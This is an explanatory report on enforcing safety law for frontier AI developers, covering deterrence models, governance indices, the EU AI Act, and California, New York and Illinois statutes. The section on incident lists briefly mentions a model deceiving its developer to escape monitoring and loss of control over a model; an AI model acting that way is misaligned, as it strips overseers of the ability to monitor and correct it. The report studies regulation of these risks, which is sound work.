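# How well democracies enforce and maintain safety rules on technology developers

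## What it takes for a safety rule to work

Safety regulation uses law to make companies reduce the dangers their products create for other people. Governments have long regulated medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants in this way. In the 2020s the European Union and some US states began regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A typical rule requires such a company to assess what harm its model could do, write down how it will keep the risk low and report serious incidents to a public body.

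After a safety law passes, someone has to notice when a developer breaks it, impose a penalty that survives the courts, and keep the rule in force long enough for the company to factor it into its plans. Democratic institutions can help with some of these tasks and hinder others, so a country can do one well and another badly. A free press and independent courts make it harder for an official to hide a violation, but the same courts hear the company's appeal, and the next election may bring in a government that wants to remove the rule.

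### Enforcement, stability and capacity

Enforcement quality is how reliably a regulator detects violations, proves them and makes the violator change its conduct or pay. Regulatory stability is how likely a rule is to stay in force and keep its meaning over the years a developer plans for. State capacity is the staff, skill, money and reach a government has to carry out its decisions.

Regulatory capacity, actual enforcement and a rule's durability can easily occur separately, though people often group them together as "good regulation". A ministry with thousands of skilled inspectors may have orders to leave a favoured company alone. A statute may go unamended for thirty years because no one has ever tried to apply it. A small, energetic office may enforce a rule well for two years and then lose its legal basis.

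State capacity limits how well a government can enforce a safety rule, but does not guarantee that it will. Dolan, in *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'*, defines state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its goals, whether or not an outsider approves of them. By that definition, a government that does not want to restrain its AI companies loses no capacity by leaving them alone.

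A rule's stability matters because developers' decisions depend on how long they expect the rule to last. Political scientists call a government's promise a credible commitment when others believe it because breaking it would be difficult or damaging to the government. A developer that expects a safety rule to be repealed within two years has a reason to put off expensive safety work, even if inspectors are diligent now.

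### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, set out the model of law-breaking from which most later work on deterrence starts. Offenders need no unusual motives, on this account; they face different costs and benefits from other people. A person commits an offence if its expected utility (its value to them, after weighting good and bad outcomes by their probabilities) exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. In symbols, the expected utility is

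EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y the gain from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, and U the value that the person puts on each outcome. In the version that FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives, the person offends if EU is positive. Raising either p or f lowers EU and may tip it below zero.

For a company facing a safety rule, it helps to split p into the separate stages at which a violator can escape. The developer then compares the cost of complying with an expected penalty E:

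E = d × s × r × k × F

- d is the chance that the regulator detects the violation.
- s is the chance that the regulator imposes a sanction once it has detected the violation.
- r is the share of the fine that survives appeal and that the state collects.
- k is the chance that the rule still applies when all this happens.
- F is the fine.

Together, d, s and r measure the quality of enforcement, while k measures stability. The legislature sets F, or at least its maximum. Multiplying these numbers is valid only if each is conditional on the others. k needs some care here because a regulator that expects parliament to repeal a rule may stop looking for violations, which would also lower d.

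As an invented example, suppose F is €300 million, d is 0.3, s is 0.5, r is 0.6 and k is 0.7. Then E is €18.9 million. None of the four fractions looks very low alone, but together they mean the developer expects to pay about six cents for each euro of the statutory fine. If complying costs €25 million, the developer gains by violating. If d rises to 0.5, E rises to €31.5 million and complying becomes cheaper.

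Each of the other terms could reverse it too. The table changes one number in the example at a time.

| Term | Value in the example | Approximate value at which complying becomes cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d (detection) | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| s (sanction) | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| r (share collected) | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| k (rule still applies) | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| F (fine) | €300 million | €397 million |

Of the four fractions, stability can add the least to E in this case. Even if no future government could change the rule, E would reach only €27 million. Raising all four fractions by a tenth would do slightly more, bringing E to €27.7 million.

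The formula treats certainty and severity as interchangeable. A fine of €500 million has the same effect on E as raising the probability of detection to 0.5. This holds only for a risk-neutral company. Becker showed that people who dislike risk fear a rare, huge penalty more than a frequent, small one with the same average, while people who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction. People with experience of the courts commonly say that certainty deters more than severity, and Becker inferred from this that offenders must, on balance, like risk. Early statistical work on seven felonies across US states supported the same conclusion. But those felonies were crimes such as burglary and car theft, and there is little reason to think the estimates apply to a company with a legal department.

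Legislators have their own reason to prefer severity, since writing a larger penalty into a statute costs nothing, whereas inspectors have to be paid. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch almost none of them and punish those few very severely. He also saw continuous political pressure to spend little on police and compensate with harsh sentences.

One obstacle, which Becker also notes, is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. Similarly, a larger F can make a longer appeal worth the lawyers' fees for a company, so r may fall as F rises. Regulators also can't collect more than the company owns.

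Enforcement also uses up resources, so a government need not aim for zero violations. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that the model yields an optimal amount of crime greater than zero. The optimum depends on the harm. Becker's measure of social loss adds the damage from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. If a single violation could hurt a great many people, the damage term dominates, and spending more on inspection is easy to justify.

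### What the formula leaves out

A developer may comply even when E is far below the cost of doing so. A public finding that it broke a safety rule could drive away customers and staff, however small the fine. Victims could also sue, which adds expected damages to the expected penalty. Liability has the same limit as fines, because a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell gave this in 1984 as one reason to regulate safety in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. Some engineers also won't release a product they think is unsafe. Becker's model includes such motives in a catch-all variable that covers law-abidingness among other things, but it doesn't explain them.

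E also leaves out what a developer may gain from breaking a rule beyond the saved cost of compliance. If safety tests take three months and a rival is about to release a similar model, the developer that skips them may win the market. So E can mislead in either direction, and it is more useful for finding the weakest part of an enforcement system than for predicting what a particular company will do.

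Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different theory of enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts with persuasion because it assumes that many violators are ignorant or disorganised and would rather comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a formal warning, then imposes civil penalties, then seeks criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base, with persuasion.

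One argument for talking to firms before punishing them is that a conversation costs less than a trial. Another is that a regulator that starts with punishment teaches well-meaning firms to hide information and call their lawyers.

This approach still relies partly on deterrence. Persuasion works as a first step partly because both sides know that penalties can follow. Without that threat, a regulator can only ask. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is in roughly that position because it has no power to punish. A regulator whose only penalty is closing the company down has a similar problem, since nobody believes it would do that over a late report.

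Frontier AI has few developers, and they deal with the same officials repeatedly. A strategy of answering cooperation with leniency works best under these conditions, but they are also the conditions in which officials grow too close to the companies. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about this and proposed giving public interest groups access to the same information as the regulator and a place in its negotiations with companies. If a first violation could do severe and irreversible harm, that counts against starting gently, because the regulator may never get the chance to escalate.

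### What counts as a democracy

Researchers who compare regimes mostly rely on two datasets. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts per country detailed questions and combines their answers statistically. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elected officials, the right to vote, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression. Its liberal democracy index adds equality before the law and limits on the executive by courts and parliament. V-Dem researchers also sort countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies, and liberal democracies.

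The older dataset, Polity, scores each state from −10 to +10 based on how it chooses its chief executive, what constrains that executive, and how open political competition is. By convention, a state with a score of +6 or more counts as a democracy. The score doesn't account for how many people can vote, so the nineteenth-century United States counts as a democracy despite slavery. The main series ends in 2018, so it doesn't cover any government's treatment of frontier AI.

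How well democracies appear to maintain safety rules depends partly on how democracy is defined. Polity and V-Dem's liberal index both count limits on the executive as part of democracy, and those limits also stop a president from cancelling a rule overnight. A finding that democracies, in this sense, have more stable rules is therefore partly true by definition.

Dolan avoids this by defining democracy only as free and fair elections. A separate variable, rule compliance, covers constraints on the executive, government integrity, the rule of law and the rules that markets need. Elections alone don't supply a competent regulator. By Dolan's count, 36 of 88 democracies, including Brazil and Mexico, have below-average state capacity, while 19 of 78 autocracies, including Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and China, have above-average capacity.

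In the broader sense, a democracy is a state with competitive elections and legal limits on the executive, and an autocracy is a state that lacks them. This sense is still the more practical one for questions about regulation, because courts and legislatures do much of the regulating.

### How the indices rank countries

Three international measures come up whenever someone claims that one country regulates better than another.

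The best-known measure is Regulatory Quality, one of the World Bank's six Worldwide Governance Indicators. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines it as perceptions of a government's ability to make and carry out policies that promote "private sector development". World Bank staff take answers from existing surveys of firms and households and from existing expert ratings, rescale each answer from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and average the answers within each source. A statistical model then assumes that every source measures the same unobserved quantity with some error, and gives more weight to the sources with less error. It produces a score from 0 to 100 with a margin of error. The global average is in the low to mid 50s.

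The score treats a lighter regulatory burden as better, which is a problem for anyone interested in safety. Its inputs include ratings of red tape, of the burden of government regulation, and of whether labour rules hinder business. A country that imposed strict and well-enforced testing duties on AI developers could lose points if businesses there complained of the burden. The effect would be tiny in practice, but it would lower the score for stronger safety enforcement. Governments have nonetheless tied decisions to the score. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, includes it on the scorecards it uses to judge countries, after subtracting the median for each income group, according to MCC's *Regulatory Quality Indicator*.

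The Rule of Law Index, published by the US-based advocacy group World Justice Project, measures enforcement more directly. One of its eight factors, regulatory enforcement, covers whether officials enforce regulations effectively, without improper influence or unreasonable delay and with due process, and whether the state takes property only lawfully and with compensation. It doesn't assess how much a country chooses to regulate, so strict rules don't lower its score. The 2025 edition draws on answers from more than 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 responses from legal practitioners and scholars, across 143 countries and jurisdictions (World Justice Project, 2025). It ranks the United Kingdom 18th and the United States 27th on regulatory enforcement (World Justice Project, 2025).

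The newest edition came out on 21 October 2026. Albania ranked 114th on regulatory enforcement, with a score of 0.42 out of 1, according to Radio Nacional's *Shteti i së drejtës, Shqipëria humbet 4 vende në renditjen botërore* (2026). The same article reports that Denmark ranked first overall with 0.90 and Venezuela ranked last with 0.26.

The overall ranking, which combines all eight factors, does not cleanly separate democracies from other regimes. Singapore is 14th, as The Straits Times' *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026) reported, ahead of the United States at 30th. India, at 88th, is only four places above China in The Indian Express' *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026).

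A country's overall score also doesn't show how much its ranking has changed in individual areas. La Opinión's *Índice mundial alerta sobre retroceso del Estado de derecho* (2026) reports that the United States fell three places overall, with a score of 0.67, and ten places in civil justice, but still ranked 20th for open government.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, scores how governments make rules. Its Indicators of Regulatory Policy and Governance rate three practices from 0 to 4: consulting the people a rule affects, estimating the rule's effects in advance, and reviewing it later. The scores come from a survey that government officials fill in and OECD staff check. They do not cover enforcement, so a country that consulted widely on an AI law and published a careful impact assessment would not score lower for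 hiring no inspectors.

These measures are very weak evidence of how well a country can regulate AI. The people who answer the World Justice Project's surveys have dealt with ordinary regulation, such as workplace safety and environmental rules. A good record there shows at most that a country can enforce rules, not that it has anyone who can examine a frontier model. The World Bank and the World Justice Project also score the wrong bodies. In Europe, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but both organisations score the member states and not the Commission. California has its own law on frontier developers but no score of its own.

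A further problem is that the World Bank's latest figures describe 2024, the year before the EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect. The indicators also change slowly. Jiang and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2024, only about 7 percent of economies improved by more than the margin of error, and about 6 percent declined by that much. For 2024, they could tell apart the scores of little more than 60 percent of country pairs. The World Bank warns that the scores are often too coarse to guide particular reforms.

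The World Justice Project's regulatory enforcement factor is one of the inputs to Regulatory Quality. Some of the agreement between the two enforcement measures comes from this overlap, so neither can be used to check the other.

### Why a count of fines is ambiguous

A count of fines is specific to one law and doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, but on its own it can't show how well the law is enforced, because it is the product of two unknowns. In Becker's notation, the number of convictions is p × O, where O is the number of offences and p is the share of them that end in conviction. Ten fines may mean ten violations, all of them caught, or a hundred violations of which the regulator caught a tenth. Zero fines may mean that every developer complied, that nobody looked, or that a regulator in the style of Ayres and Braithwaite found violations and persuaded the companies to fix them.

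Changes in the number of fines are also hard to interpret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator doubles its chance of catching violators from 0.1 to 0.2, which cuts violations from 100 to 70. Fines rise from 10 to 14 even though behaviour has improved, and a critic could take the rise as proof that the law is failing. Whether fines rise or fall depends on how strongly violators respond to better detection. Becker reported that for major felonies in the United States the response was generally less than proportional, in which case better detection produces more convictions and fewer crimes.

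The count becomes informative once the regulator also publishes how many companies it inspected, how it chose them and how many it found in breach. The selection method matters because inspectors who follow up complaints will find a higher rate of violations than exists across the industry. Random selection removes that bias and can also deter violations. Jiang and colleagues cite a field experiment on local road projects in Southeast Asia in which randomised audits reduced corruption more than community monitoring did. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator could inspect all of them and choose at random which models and safety claims to examine.

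## How legislatures write safety rules for AI developers

Inspectors can only enforce duties that a legislature has written into law, and by December 2026 few legislatures had written any for AI developers. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have laws that require developers of the most capable models to assess or disclose the models' dangers. In California and New York, bills lost much of their content before the governor signed them. The EU passed broad duties first and added details later.

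### The EU's broad duties and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In practice, these duties apply to models trained with at least about 10^23 operations, a low threshold for a model in 2026.

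The EU's AI Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

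The EU AI Act doesn't specify how much a company must do to meet its duty to evaluate a model. The company could ask the model a hundred chemistry questions or spend three months testing it with outside specialists. Legislators left the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025 after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show how it does so.

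Under the Code's safety chapter, a provider writes a framework for judging risk, including the level at which a risk stops being acceptable. For each model, it then identifies the severe harms the model could contribute to, such as attacks with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control or large-scale manipulation. It tests the model for these risks, adds safeguards and compares the remaining risk with its own limit. If the risk is too high, the provider must not proceed. It explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a report on the model, which it must keep up to date.

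The Code also gives providers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The rules for near misses are much looser, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A provider must report a near miss to the AI Office only if it has reasonable grounds to think that the near miss seriously undermines the model's safety case.

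Companies fought hardest over who does the testing. The EU's AI Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but its Code of Practice does, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider can't find qualified experts. Industry representatives argued that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies shouldn't be left to judge the safety of their own models.

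### California's veto and the law that followed

California's first attempt went further than the EU's. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, along with some modified versions. Its most disputed provision would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have imposed duties on auditors and required operators of computing clusters to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even staunch supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

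Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and legislators wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations. Analysts for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a light-touch approach that relied on transparency.

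Newsom signed SB 53 even though it doesn't address his stated reason for the veto. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Legislators also dropped a provision in an earlier draft that told the attorney general to propose ways of covering less wealthy developers if they posed a substantial danger, though only the legislature could have enacted those proposals.

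California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, so developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

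Under California's SB 53, developers write most of the safety standard they must follow. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which makes the company's voluntary promises legally binding. But it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to do "appropriate testing" than a promise to run forty named tests, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

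### How New York and Illinois changed the template

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. An early text from the New York State Senate required developers to test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, name senior staff responsible for compliance, and write their safety protocols in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. According to CSIS, an earlier version would also have stopped developers from releasing high-risk models in the state.

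Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law has no outside audit requirement or whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than the original proposal.

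New York's law did gain some provisions in the process. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", wording that Illinois's law lacks. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports, and large developers will pay for its work. The department can also write further rules, so it could restore, without another vote, some of the detail that legislators removed.

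Illinois went furthest, and is the only state to require a yearly independent audit. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, including whether it followed its own framework, but doesn't judge whether the model is safe. The state gets a redacted copy of the report.

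By early December 2026, only California's law was fully in effect.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
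| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Few events count as incidents, so the short deadlines matter less than they seem to. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law use the same list of incidents. It includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does) and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, meaning a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to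 over $1 billion in property damage. The only item that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test for such behaviour, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

A developer would therefore not have to tell either state that a thief had copied a frontier model's weights, as long as nobody was hurt. The EU defines a serious incident much more broadly, though most of its reporting deadlines are longer.

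### Which provisions survive

CSIS compared nine sets of rules: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine included a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and some form of publication. The state bills that passed stayed close to what leading companies already did, while the most demanding ones failed or lost their strictest provisions. None of the newer state bills includes a full shutdown requirement.

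The sample is small, and the cases aren't independent. New York and Illinois both borrowed from California, and CSIS suggests that the final text of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. The three laws are therefore closer to one success and two adaptations than to three separate tests of what a legislature will accept. Illinois's audit requirement also shows that a stronger provision can survive. OpenAI and Anthropic supported that bill throughout, so whether a provision passes may depend on whether the leading developers find it acceptable.

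Rules that follow industry practice are weaker when that practice is poor. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. Making such practices compulsory still helps, because the law covers companies that had published little and makes it harder for others to weaken their practices. In New York, for instance, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

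Other bills never reach a governor. The Trump administration opposes most state regulation of AI, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In 2026 the White House pressed Utah legislators to abandon HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, and applied pressure over a bill in Tennessee. The Utah bill failed. It might have failed anyway, as most bills do, but the intervention made supporting it politically riskier, especially for Republicans.

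A change of government can have the same effect without outside pressure. Chile's AI bill had been before the legislature since 2024 when a new administration took office in March 2026. Two experts told Schwab and colleagues that the new administration hadn't supported the bill. Academics, companies and civil society groups had opposed the government's version at public hearings.

### Lighter law in Britain, Japan and South Korea

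Britain has no AI act. Schwab and colleagues found 44 British provisions that relate to general-purpose AI. Twelve are binding, all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none of these puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. AISI, Britain's testing institute, examines only the models companies choose to submit.

Japan's 2025 act to promote AI research and use requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures but sets no penalties. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule that reaches general-purpose AI. A Japanese expert they interviewed said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The government's purchasing guideline, for example, requires suppliers to test AI systems before release and again after a major update. A company that wants government contracts has good reason to comply, but a foreign developer that doesn't sell to the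 Japanese state may feel much less pressure.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law, took effect in January 2026, but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The strictest safety duties apply only if a model took more than 10^26 operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and could have a severe impact. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore face the EU's systemic-risk duties but not Korea's strictest ones. The grace period gives companies time to prepare, but while it lasts, the chance of a sanction (s in the expected-penalty formula) is close to zero.

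### Powers and expertise in different bodies

These three countries are part of a wider pattern. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty "middle powers" (jurisdictions, including the EU, that influence AI rules but have no frontier developer of their own). They found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI, only 22 percent of them in binding law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions.

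Rules on testing were weaker still. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and only two of those required anything of the company that built the model. One is in the EU AI Act and the other is Article 30 of Korea's act. According to the paper's abstract, only the EU imposes such a duty, so the Korean article may not require much.

The mapping also covered 144 public bodies that deal with AI. Nearly half had enforcement powers, but most of those were older ministries and regulators whose authority came from other fields. Of the 31 AI-specific bodies, only four had enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that could evaluate models, but only the AI Office could act on its findings.

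Splitting the work this way can succeed if a safety institute passes the problems it finds to a regulator with the power to fine. But legislatures have to write that link into law, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost none had. Their count covers legal texts and gives minor and major provisions equal weight, so it is weak evidence of how companies behave. The Japanese example suggests that the count understates the pressure on companies in some countries.

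An existing regulator such as a financial supervisor can put pressure on a bank over AI without waiting for a new statute, because the bank already depends on the supervisor's approval. The supervisor doesn't have this power over the company that trained the model.

### Why the rules are weak

One explanation for vague duties is that legislators know too little about AI to write precise ones. Some evidence supports this. Most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected name a type of test without giving a threshold, a benchmark or a definition of failure, and the EU left the details to experts because the technology was so new.

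But a lack of expertise probably explains vague first drafts better than it explains why legislators delete precise provisions they have already written. New York also removed whistleblower protections, which take no knowledge of machine learning to write. California legislators took the requirement for outside evaluation out of SB 53 even though the state's experts had discussed the value of such evaluation in their report.

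Lobbying is a better explanation for the cuts. CSIS describes fierce opposition to compulsory outside evaluation in New York and strong industry resistance to SB 1047. Pritzker blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians who are "captive to special interests", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). But Pritzker's claim is a politician's accusation, and CSIS's evidence is mostly that legislators removed provisions after companies objected to them. A good argument might have persuaded the legislators, or they might have needed votes for some other reason.

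The industry is also divided. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits in the Illinois bill because no national standards exist for them, while OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill. Companies can also influence a bill by supporting it. Amendments to the Illinois bill delayed the audits by a year and ruled out private lawsuits. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

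Fear of losing a technological race explains the federal government's position well, since the Trump administration openly justifies deregulation by the need to stay ahead of China. It explains less about the middle powers, most of which lack binding rules even though they have no frontier developer to hold back. Some may worry about investment instead. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada was reluctant to pass a general AI law because it wanted to commercialise the technology. Kenya and Nigeria, which have little AI industry to protect, have drafted some of the sample's most demanding duties for providers, though neither has passed them.

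Of the three explanations, lobbying seems to matter most in the American states, and fear of a race seems to matter most in Washington. No one has yet traced individual deletions to their causes, which would require interviews and drafting records.

### Would regulation lose the race?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the view that a country should win the AI race first and regulate later. Supporters of this view hold that every extra month of speed helps national security more than removing any danger through early oversight would. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained from leading exceeds the new dangers of moving fast.

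Abiri responds to the claim about lasting leads by arguing that American leads have been short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from competing models, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Abiri attributes this to capabilities spreading through cheaper training, published models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs.

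Those figures are old for AI, and a narrow gap in popularity doesn't prove equal ability. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Abiri accepts that even a temporary lead could justify some sacrifice if it brought a decisive benefit, such as securing critical infrastructure. A short lead might also grow if AI speeds up the development of later models, and data from 2024 can't rule that out.

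Some safety rules slow developers much more than others. A country with a six-month lead that required six weeks of outside testing before each release would give up almost a quarter of its lead in released products. The delay wouldn't build up from one model to the next if developers kept working on their next model during the tests. SB 53 causes far less delay because it mostly requires documents that the leading companies were already publishing. The race argument is therefore weak against the state laws that passed, and stronger against the release bans and compulsory testing that legislators removed.

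Some safety duties also help a country keep its lead in AI. A developer that secures its model weights makes them harder for a rival state to steal, and both the EU's rules and the three state laws cover weight security. Abiri's title refers to a wider problem, in which each country cites its rivals' speed as a reason to drop its own safeguards. This leaves all of them exposed to accidents and misuse. One country can't solve that problem alone, but it can reduce the danger from models its own companies build.

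### The risk of fixing the wrong duties

A better reason for caution is that early rules may regulate the wrong things and then be hard to change. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order President Biden issued in 2023. Training has since become more efficient, so a model below the threshold can now do what once took a much larger one. According to CSIS, public estimates by the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 put only three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Another weakness of the threshold is that companies often keep their training compute secret, so the true numbers are probably higher.

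New York's legislators tried to address this by covering distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn attention to the technique in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. But a developer might reach the same result by another method the bill didn't mention, and the final law leaves distillation out. Schwab and colleagues make a similar point about the rules in their sample, many of which were written before there was a settled view of what governments were regulating. Any later bill that copies SB 53 will also repeat its mistakes.

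The risk that rules will go out of date is a stronger argument against some duties than others. A fixed compute threshold or a list of required tests can be outdated within a year or two. Requirements for incident reports and whistleblower protections stay useful for longer, and they give legislators information they would need for any later rule. The EU can bring a smaller model under its strictest duties without changing the law, which American states can't do. Illinois requires its emergency management agency to recommend updates to its law, but the first report isn't due until January 2029, two and a half years after Governor Pritzker signed the law.

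## How regulators find violations

Most duties that legislators have placed on AI developers concern work inside the company. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but an outsider can't easily tell whether its staff ran the tests the framework describes, or what they did when a model failed one. The chance of detection (d in the expected-penalty formula) is therefore high for a missing document and may be very low for missing safety work. To raise the chance of detecting missing work, a regulator needs access to the company's records, models or people.

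### The AI Office's powers in order

The EU's AI Office begins by talking to companies. Since August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models took effect, its staff have held informal "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers explain how they assess and reduce risks. The Office gained formal powers on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still describes the dialogues as a first tool of choice. The Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues aren't enough.

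Talking to companies had not always been enough to get information from them. In March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even the summary of training data that the AI Act already required, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

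Once the European Commission sends a formal request for information, the provider "shall supply" what it asks for, according to the law's current text on the Commission's *Article 91* page. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Ignoring it or giving a misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as breaking a safety duty, which the Commission's *Article 101* page gives as 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

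The AI Office's first requests to providers had the confusing title "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and must reply only to a request made by formal decision. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the AI Act makes the same distinction for AI systems that the Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. But Article 91, which covers the models themselves, provides for only one kind of request, and the provider must answer it. A company could still cite the title in court to defend not answering, though the wording of the law gives that argument little support.

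If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives a second ground, only for models with systemic risk. The Office can evaluate these models to investigate a danger at EU level, even if the provider has answered its questions well. A scientific panel can prompt this by sending the Office an alert. At least a simple majority of the panel must support the alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act.

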